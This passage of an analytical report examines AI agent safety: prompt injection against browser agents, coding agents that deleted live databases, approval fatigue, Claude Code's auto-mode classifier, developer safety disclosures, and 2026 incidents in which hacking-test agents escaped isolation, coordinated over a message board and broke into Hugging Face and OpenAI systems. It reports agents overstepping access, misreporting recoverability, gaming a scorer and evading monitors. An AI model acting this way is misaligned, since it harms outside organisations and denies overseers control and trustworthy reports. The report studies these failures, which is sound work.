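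Anthropic trains its models partly on attacks it finds by monitoring real use, which is some evidence for the first premise. But OpenAI found the resignation attack with its own automated attacker, and Anthropic found the e-mail deletion in its own tests, so neither company needed customers to discover those faults. Paid testers with dummy accounts could probably find many more, though they might not do the careless things people do with their own accounts.

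Limiting access offers little protection unless the limit is tight. A pilot with 1,000 people is a small experiment, unlike a launch to most of ChatGPT's paying customers. The Decoder noted that ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users and wrote that real victims were almost certain. OpenClaw had no limit on access, and because it is open source, its developer can't withdraw copies that people have already installed.

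Anthropic mostly followed the fourth premise. It improved its safeguards before opening the extension to all Max users, though its test of them turned out to be too easy. OpenAI also kept repairing Atlas, but it had told users in July 2025 that it would keep adjusting how much oversight the agent required to make it more useful. A company that earns money from a more useful agent may be tempted to decide too soon that a fault is under control.

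Anthropic also argued that browser agents were inevitable and that others were already appearing. If customers will use such agents anyway, a cautious developer may do some good by offering a safer one. However, every developer can make this argument about its competitors, which could lead to the kind of race among software firms that Shavit and colleagues imagined.

### Users who can't judge the risk, and people who never agreed to it

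The second premise is the weakest. A user deciding whether to give an agent access to their email would need to know how often attackers try, how often they succeed and what they could take. OpenAI gave no success rate in the Atlas launch post. Anthropic published success rates, but those for Opus 4.5 differed by a factor of about 12 depending on the test. Users also can't check for hidden instructions by looking at the page, because attackers can make them invisible to people.

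The companies respond by giving users simple rules, such as staying logged out when possible, starting with trusted sites and reading confirmation requests. These rules are sensible, but starting with trusted sites doesn't help much with e-mail, because a stranger can send a message to a user's inbox even if Gmail itself is trustworthy.

Warnings take a company little effort and work only if people read and act on them, as with the disclaimer that one IBM developer disliked. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT agent users are responsible for the loss if their data leaks. Anthropic's automatic check partly addresses Willison's complaint, because the company now does some of the checking it used to leave to users.

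A warning doesn't protect people who don't use the agent. A user's mailbox holds other people's private information, such as a colleague's illness or a client's finances. Those people never agreed to let an agent read their messages, and they can't choose logged-out mode or refuse a confirmation request. In their launch posts, OpenAI and Anthropic described prompt injection mainly as a danger to the user's own data and accounts.

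OpenAI's comparison with scams suggests the reply that people already share secrets with friends who might fall for a fraudulent email, and few would say those friends need permission to keep using email. Unlike a friend, OpenAI can also watch for attacks across all its users and quickly block one that works, an advantage Willison acknowledged. But many people's agents run on the same model, so one malicious message might work on many of them before OpenAI notices.

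Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, so consent can't be an absolute requirement. Most countries deal with that risk by licensing drivers and requiring insurance that pays injured pedestrians. OpenAI's bug bounty rewards researchers who report faults in ChatGPT agent, but it doesn't compensate a client whose confidential e-mail has already leaked.

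## Coding agents that damaged live systems, and whom the companies blamed

A coding agent may have access to the live systems that customers depend on, where one command can destroy data. Between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents damaged such systems at Replit, Amazon and PocketOS, and each accident led to a public argument about who was to blame.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that builds software from a user's descriptions. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, tried it in a 12-day experiment, NDTV reported. On day nine, according to Tom's Hardware, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. SFist (2025), citing screenshots Lemkin posted on 18 July, reported that the agent had also ignored an instruction to show him all changes before making them.

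When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked". Fortune (2025) reported that it also told him he couldn't restore the data, but he then recovered it manually. The agent's confession, which many headlines quoted, is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation when asked for one, and this model had just been wrong about whether the data was recoverable.

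Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He did not blame Lemkin, offered him a refund and promised an investigation. Replit began separating development databases, used for testing, from the live databases that customers use, so that an agent that ignores a freeze while building software can destroy only test data. Masad also announced better recovery tools and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them.

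### Amazon, December 2025

Amazon was much less apologetic. In mid-December 2025, engineers at its cloud business, AWS, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Four people told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. The Decoder summarised their account in February 2026.

Hart (2026) explained in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes but had the permissions of the engineer using it. A copy of the Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, adds that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It called this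 "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

Amazon then published a rebuttal saying that the accident affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It blamed "user error" and said a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the mistake but pointed out that an agent had made it.

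Amazon also added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. These would be sensible whether the engineer or the agent was at fault. Amazon had a commercial reason to blame the engineer, because it sells Kiro and had been urging its staff to use it.

In March, Amazon issued a second rebuttal, about outages in its retail business. It said that only one of them involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as unrelated to AI. It said its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have, which implies that the engineer was at fault for following the tool's advice.

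### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment (a copy of the system for tests) when a login failed. It searched for another credential, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups on the volume.

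The next day, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. Railway later recovered the data.

Crane blamed Cursor, whose advertised guardrails had not stopped the deletion, and Railway, which had let one request erase a volume without confirmation. He left discussion of the model's responsibility for a later post. PocketOS had created the credential to manage web domains, and Crane said he had received no warning that it could also delete live data.

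Railway's admission was unusually specific. Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's website, but could not undo one requested by a program. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to programs' requests and also delayed the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab disputed Crane's claim that every credential carried full powers, because Railway offered narrower ones. But he conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave PocketOS far more access than it needed.

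### Three ways of assigning fault

The arguments over these accidents blame the model, the person who gave it access, or the design of the permissions. Each explanation has something to support it in all three cases:

| Where the fault lies | Replit | Amazon | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It ignored a freeze and an instruction to show changes first | It chose to delete a live environment | It used a credential from an unrelated file to delete data nobody had asked it to delete |
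| The person who granted access | Lemkin let the agent work on a project with live data | An engineer had unusually broad permissions | PocketOS kept a powerful credential where the agent could find it |
| The design of the permissions | Replit had not automatically separated test and live data | The agent inherited an engineer's powers and needed no second approval | One request could erase the database and its backups |

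At PocketOS, a more careful model, a credential with narrower permissions or a delay before deletion would each have prevented the loss, so showing that the accident wouldn't have happened without a given fault doesn't settle who was to blame. It is more useful to ask who could reasonably have foreseen the danger and removed it.

Model developers can foresee some of this damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "overeager" behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. In one example, an agent failed to log in and began searching for other credentials. Anthropic had reported overeager behaviour in the system card for Opus 4.6, the model that Crane was using, so the PocketOS accident was a serious case of a known fault. The case against Kiro's model is weaker, because the public accounts don't give the engineer's instructions,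 and deleting and rebuilding an environment that nobody is using can be a reasonable repair.

It is fair to blame the person who granted access if they understood what they were granting. Amazon's phrase "broader permissions than expected" suggests that someone did not. Crane also misunderstood his credential, which Railway admitted was easy to do. PocketOS was still careless to leave any credential for its hosting company in a file that an agent could read, but a small firm is less able to foresee the consequences than the company that designed the credential.

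Permission design is the most useful explanation, because a well-designed limit works even when the model misbehaves and the user makes a mistake. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, goes further and calls these accidents "tool failures" rather than agent failures. He was writing for Prisma, which sells database tools, and missing safeguards are easier to identify after an accident. Railway could change its own deletion rules but not Anthropic's model, so its choice of remedy doesn't prove that the model wasn't at fault. Still, all three companies, including the one that blamed its own employee, responded by changing what an agent could reach or undo, or who had to approve its access.

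IBM's developers had disagreed in much the same way about whether to blame an agent or the worker using it. The same question arises when a person approves an agent's command. If a user clicks "approve" on a command that destroys a database, a company can call the accident user error, but that is only fair if the user had a realistic chance of noticing the danger.

### Why people approve almost everything

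*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of accidents in which agents damaged users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, some of which also involved automatic approval, the request did not explain what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user is approving whatever the script contains.

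Anthropic first reported that users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. The high rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that many were harmless. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, whereas a permission request may show only a line of code.

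Anthropic tested people's attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose, so they were probably less careful than a programmer whose company's database is at stake. But that is less likely to explain why refusals fell during the session, because they had nothing to lose at the start either.

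Developers can reduce this fatigue by running an agent in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can work without reaching anything else, and requiring approval only for actions outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's approval requests by 84%, but notes that the protection depends on configuring the sandbox correctly.

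### How software practitioners answer permission requests

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked people who work with such agents how they decide what to let the agents do. They interviewed 18 software practitioners, half of them in Sweden, between June and August, and used the answers to design a survey. Of the 115 people who gave usable responses, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

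| Answer from the 107 respondents | Share |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant full administrative control of the machine | 56.1% |
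| Would never let an agent delete files | 23.4% |

Practitioners were much more comfortable with requests that could do little damage. Of them, 98.1% were more likely to grant an agent read access than other permissions, and 82.2% were more willing to approve an action in an isolated environment. They also considered whether the request made sense for the task. This is a reasonable way to save attention, but it might not have helped Crane, whose agent found a credential on its own.

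These results are self-reported, and people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to volunteer. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the share who had become less careful is an underestimate. In the survey, 73.0% claimed to understand fully how their agents behave, while almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. Interviews may reveal gaps that a tick-box answer does not, though most of these lasted less than an hour.

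The interviews show that people who mean to be careful with agents become less careful under work pressure. One participant, P17, complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds", which removed much of the benefit of using an agent. P03 was at first concerned about permissions but stopped caring as similar requests kept appearing. P08 described a three-hour deadline that left no time to read the output.

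Refusing an agent's request did not always work either. P12 refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex during a debugging session, after which the agent stopped asking and continued with a different method. P12 couldn't tell whether the new method respected the original refusal. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a user who refuses access to a password file may be happy for the agent to finish the job without the password, or may want it to leave the protected account alone.

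They also recommend that requests show whether the user can undo an action, and that developers not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. Among practitioners, 57.9% asked for permanent logs and 56.1% for finer permissions, though finer permissions may help less than they hope. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that participants wrote in advance stopped less overreach than approving each action did, partly because participants often chose to have the agent ask them later.

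### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic responded by letting a classifier make most of the decisions, as it also does in Cowork. In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit code inside the project without a check. The classifier examines riskier actions, such as terminal commands and requests to outside services, before they run.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier that a dangerous action is safe. It also removes the web pages and files that the agent has read, which might contain a prompt injection. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

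The check has two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic tested them on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 overeager actions from real sessions:

| Check | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

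The second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 20, but lets through roughly five more of the 52 dangerous actions. Anthropic knowingly accepted this tradeoff and called the resulting 17% miss rate "the honest number". With only 52 examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

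Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option and said it was "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviewed every action carefully. On 7 August 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans, starting a week later. It planned to do the same for large corporate customers after giving their administrators time to review the change. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a later version in which auto mode is the built-in default on every plan. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps.

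The main evidence for the change is the tester experiment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because people chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

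A quarter of interactive sessions already began with permission checks switched off, and auto mode adds protection for those users. It is harder to justify for careful programmers, who may catch far more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. That advice relies on users being much more attentive than the company's testers were, and people used to automatic approval may not notice when a task starts to involve such a change.

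Anthropic made auto mode the default for its own staff too, so it accepts some of the same risk on its own systems. The classifier stopped an agent on those systems that was about to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and delete training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Anthropic also stopped charging customers on most plans for running the classifier, and it now bears that cost itself. But auto mode also has commercial appeal. Anthropic advertised that business-plan customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes.

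About one in ten dangerous commands in the experiment still got past auto mode. When a user has approved such a command, a company can argue, as Amazon did, that a person made the mistake. Under auto mode, Anthropic's classifier decides whether to allow the command, using settings that Anthropic chose, so it would be much harder to blame a deleted database on user error.

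## What developers publish about safety, and what they leave out

Anthropic published the share of overeager actions that its auto mode misses, but developers of competing agents usually don't publish this figure. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) records what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025.

### How the researchers chose and described the agents

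Staufer and colleagues used language models to search for candidates, then screened the 95 they found. To qualify, an agent had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things on a computer, and handle varied, loosely worded tasks. It also needed some sign of importance, such as at least 10,000 web searches or a developer worth $1 billion or more. Finally, it had to be available to the public and usable for general tasks without engineering skills.

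Of the 30 agents in the index, 12 are chat applications with tools, five work mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 automate work inside businesses. The index leaves out agents that companies use only internally. An earlier edition covered 67 agents in less depth, including some from academic groups.

The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, from its price to its emergency stop. They relied on public material and did not test the agents' behaviour. They wrote "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they had confirmed that something did not exist. A second researcher checked every entry, and the companies had four weeks to correct mistakes. Only 23% replied, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

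### Where the blanks are

Eight of the fields deal with safety: guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents. These fields have 240 entries across the 30 agents, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of those entries (56%). In the other 37 fields, about 8% of entries were blank.

The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information about testing by outsiders. Only four had a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. Manus and an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had information in just one.

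Counting blanks is a rough way to measure openness. The incident field is normally blank for an agent with no reported incidents, so a developer can hardly get a full score unless it has had one. Twenty-two agents had no incidents on record. Even if all 22 counted as blanks, removing that field would leave 113 of 210 entries empty, or 54%, so the main result still holds.

Business agents had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries blank, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. In February 2026, the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* had reported slightly more gaps for browser agents (64%) than for business agents (63%), but later corrections reversed the order. The order of these two means little, because the index includes only five browser agents and a single entry moves their figure by 2.5 percentage points.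 However, gaps in browser agents' records are more worrying in one respect, because these agents tend to act with the least supervision.

Staufer and colleagues also report that most agents don't identify themselves as AI by default. They base this on 21 of the 30 agents having no documented default, but some of those may identify themselves without the developer having written it down. Firmer evidence is that six agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, and that only seven developers publish stable details that let a website recognise the agent. The company behind one agent, Browser Use, advertises that it browses "like a human".

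### Capability and safety, side by side

Leon Staufer, the lead researcher, said in the Cambridge release that developers are "much more forthcoming about the capabilities" of their agents than about safety. He called this a weaker form of "safety washing", in which a company publishes reassuring principles but little of the evidence people need to judge the risk.

The figures partly support him. Developers have published capability benchmark results for nine of the 30 agents and internal safety results for five, so both kinds of results are uncommon. The gap between principles and evidence is wider. The documents for 15 agents refer to a safety framework (a policy on how the company handles risk), but only four agents have their own system card.

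The index's case studies of ChatGPT agent and Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, show how much the public record can vary:

| | ChatGPT agent | Perplexity Comet |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
| Human approval | Required for sensitive steps such as checkout | Carries on without approval once started |
| Safety evaluation of the agent | Published in its own system card | None found |
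| Containment | Runs on a separate virtual computer with limited network access | None found beyond defences against prompt injection |
| Identification to websites | Signs its requests so that a site can verify them | Perplexity publishes identifiers, but Amazon threatened legal action over Comet not identifying itself as an agent |

Comet has more freedom, and outsiders know less about how safely it acts. Perplexity has published research on reducing prompt injection but not on how well Comet resists it. In 2025, security researchers found that hidden text on a web page could make Comet carry out an attacker's commands. Staufer and colleagues found no capability benchmarks for Comet either, so customers had to rely on Perplexity's claim that it works "just like a human assistant".

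The table doesn't prove that Comet is less safe. OpenAI's system card reports how often ChatGPT agent's model failed to resist attempts to make it send out private data. Comet has no comparable published figure, and it might have done better or worse. A developer that measures its failures and publishes them, as Anthropic did with Claude for Chrome, can easily look worse than one that doesn't.

### Why a model's system card doesn't cover the agent

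Many developers rely on a system card for the language model underneath their agent. The card can show how the model responds to dangerous requests, but much of an agent's risk depends on what the model is connected to.

Suppose two shops build support agents on the same model. The first agent reads the returns policy and drafts replies for an employee to send. The second can issue refunds itself and keeps notes on each customer. A customer sends both shops an e-mail with hidden text claiming that a manager has approved a full refund. If the model treats the claim as true, the first agent writes a bad draft, which the employee may catch, but the second issues the refund and its shop loses money. The false approval may also stay in the second agent's notes and cause more errors in later conversations. Both shops can cite the same system card, though the second has taken on much more risk.

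Test results change with the setting. In tests of Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded when the model operated a computer through its screen but not in a restricted coding environment. Some of Anthropic's model cards include tests like these. The results are most informative about agents with similar tools and permissions.

Often no single company can examine every part of an agent. HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-management software, lets its customers assemble agents that run on OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't design these agents, HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the customers can't inspect the model. HubSpot holds security and privacy certificates and had another company try to break into its system, but it published neither the method nor the results. Even a good result would mainly apply to the platform, since the customer decides which of the agent's actions need approval.

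Outside China, nearly all the agents depend on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Staufer warned that a fault in one model could spread to hundreds of agents. Because so many agents share these models, researchers can also learn something about most agents by studying a few models thoroughly, though they would still need to test each agent's tools and permissions separately.

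### What silence can prove

A developer that publishes nothing about safety may have done no safety work, but there are more innocent explanations. The more often developers that test their agents keep the results private, the less silence should count against a developer. If a share *q* of the developers that test publish nothing, and developers that haven't tested have nothing to publish, silence multiplies the odds that a developer hasn't tested by 1/*q*.

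Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has neglected testing, then learns that it has published nothing about safety. That chance rises to 67% if half of the developers that do test also publish nothing, but only to 53% if nine in ten do. Silence is therefore stronger evidence against a company like OpenAI, which often publishes system cards, than against a business-software firm whose careful competitors publish nothing either.

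Developers do some safety work that they don't publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine AI companies, describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum reported in February 2026 that members had done so, but did not say which members or what kinds of incident were involved. A business-software company may also show its test results to a customer who signs a confidentiality agreement. But a company may keep results private because they are bad.

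Security can also justify some secrecy. TechNet, an industry group that represents Google, opposed a California disclosure bill, arguing that it could expose trade secrets or magnify security vulnerabilities. The security risk is a good reason to withhold a working attack or the exact rules of a filter, but a poor reason to withhold whether outsiders have tested an agent or how often attacks succeed overall. OpenAI and Anthropic have published attack success rates without explaining how to repeat the attacks.

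A small company might also reasonably leave much of the safety work to its model supplier, which has more money and expertise. The researchers recorded only information about the agent itself, so the small company's entries would be blank even if its supplier had tested the model well. But the supplier can't test a combination of tools it has never seen. Staufer and colleagues argue that documents covering only the model may give buyers and regulators false assurance, and that responsibility is spread so widely that nobody clearly has it.

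They concede that they may have missed internal evaluations, and that Chinese developers may follow standards without documenting it publicly. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on developers having neglected testing, because a buyer who can't see test results can't judge the risk, whether the developer withheld them or never ran the tests. They suggest that voluntary reporting is not enough and that governments may need to require structured disclosure, as they already do when a company sells shares to the public. This is a good argument for more disclosure, but a blank entry doesn't show that a particular developer was careless.

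### How openly companies speak about extreme risk

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. One indicator, "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", covers whether a company and its leaders publicly acknowledge that AI could cause a catastrophe, and how often, how specifically and how prominently they discuss it. This indicator draws on blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements, but excludes safety papers, model cards and formal safety frameworks, which other indicators cover.

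A company can therefore do well on this indicator while publishing very little about its own models. The experts graded whole areas and gave no separate mark for speech, but the institute's notes on what leaders said can be set beside the grades in two areas that depend more on tests and documents:

| Company | Public statements on extreme risk | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
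| Anthropic | Among the most consistent | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Occasional, and more optimistic than before | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Regular from its own leaders, but not from Google's | C+ | C |
| Meta | Once muted, more frequent since 2025 | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Frequent from Elon Musk, none from the company | D- | D |
| Z.ai | Some from its leaders, none from the company | F | D- |
| Mistral | Dismissive | F | F |

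Developers that talk more about AI's risks mostly publish more about safety too, but xAI is a clear exception. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told jurors in the 2026 Musk v. Altman trial that AI "could kill us all". Yet the experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and the company did not answer the institute's survey. Z.ai's chief executive signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, but the company has not published a safety framework.

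OpenAI's tone became calmer, but its documents did not become worse than its competitors'. In 2023 Altman spoke of "lights out for all of us", and by 2025 he expected the arrival of superintelligence to feel "impressive but manageable". Two of the experts still judged OpenAI's risk testing to be the broadest among the nine companies.

The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't independently verify what companies report and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. Its grades for information sharing, the area that includes the speech indicator, also depend on whether a company answered the institute's survey and endorsed its statement on superintelligence. A company that is open about its own risks could therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the institute.

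Developers can also change the promises they publish. The experts criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Axios (2026), in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, took the report to suggest that voluntary safeguards were eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had meanwhile put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25%, so the company was loosening its commitments while its warnings grew more serious. Outsiders could see the change because Anthropic had published the earlier version, but they could not make the same comparison for Mistral, which had published no framework.

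## The agent break-ins of 2026 and what the companies said

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the computer systems of outside organisations during tests of hacking ability. Developers use these tests to find out how dangerous a model is before they release it. None of the companies had meant to attack a real target, so each had to explain why its model had attacked one. They disagreed about how much the model was to blame, and Anthropic later withdrew part of its explanation.

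### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks that each hide a secret answer. Its models had never solved 198 of them, and some of those may have no solution. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they helped one another through an improvised message board, got online, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

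Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack from start to finish, and that it had informed law enforcement. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff had to use an openly available model instead. Hugging Face makes money from open models, so it had a reason to publicise this. Still, OpenAI had left its filters off for the test, so the attackers had fewer restrictions than the people investigating them.

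On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. An internal alert on 19 July started an investigation, which traced the attack to OpenAI's agents the next day. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

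In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". This admission also advertised its models. In the headline, OpenAI said that it and Hugging Face would "partner to address" the incident, which presented it as a shared problem even though OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI also invited security teams to apply for access to its models for defence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions at a round table on 23 July, saying that the company was still investigating.

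On 26 August, OpenAI published a full report, and METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, published another on how the agents had behaved. About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on the board, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

The outside researchers also corrected OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motive. In July OpenAI had written that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. But according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any task within about four hours. They had also read that the automatic scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating. The most common reason agents gave in their chain of thought for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick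 it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked for cheating, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

The agents' written reasoning contained many warnings. One agent called an action against Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" but kept working toward a solution. Others declined to take part, and one described what it saw on the board as "clearly unethical". At most six agents considered alerting a person, and none did, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). OpenAI had monitors that read chains of thought but had not switched them on for these tests. The company later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

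### Warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before July. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about the board, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, Axios reported. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI opened a security investigation, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. By 8 July, the agents had found another way to communicate with each other.

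The leaders who handled the crash did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. The IBM developers had described a similar problem, in which one team knows about a weakness and another has the power to deal with it. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

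OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the accompanying blog post, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". The second wording admits a mistake rather than just a missed opportunity. The difference may matter to lawyers, because Alabama's attorney general had just subpoenaed OpenAI and other states had asked it to preserve its documents.

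The phrase "during model evaluation" in OpenAI's July headline also turned out to be too narrow. The unauthorised messages had begun in May during training, when a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing well. In one training run, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they were not supposed to touch, and that some earned rewards for it. The company therefore thinks it may have accidentally taught the model some of the behaviour behind the attack.

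Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe working at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. They took no payment from the company, and wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. But their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, and they did not assess the company's safeguards, investigation or planned repairs. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July.

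That left out the agents' attack on OpenAI itself. By 19 July they had gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others told NPR that this attack was much more worrying than the one on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had said little about it. NPR also reported that independent researchers had found further incidents that they say OpenAI knew about and kept quiet.

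Forlini also noticed that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. Those instructions could show whether anyone had told the agents to leave real companies alone, which became important in Anthropic's case.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day, after seeing signs that models might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, all in tests built by Irregular, an outside company that measures models' hacking ability. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, so Anthropic could probably have kept the incidents secret. Anthropic described all three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30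 July.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as a fictional target. It obtained passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

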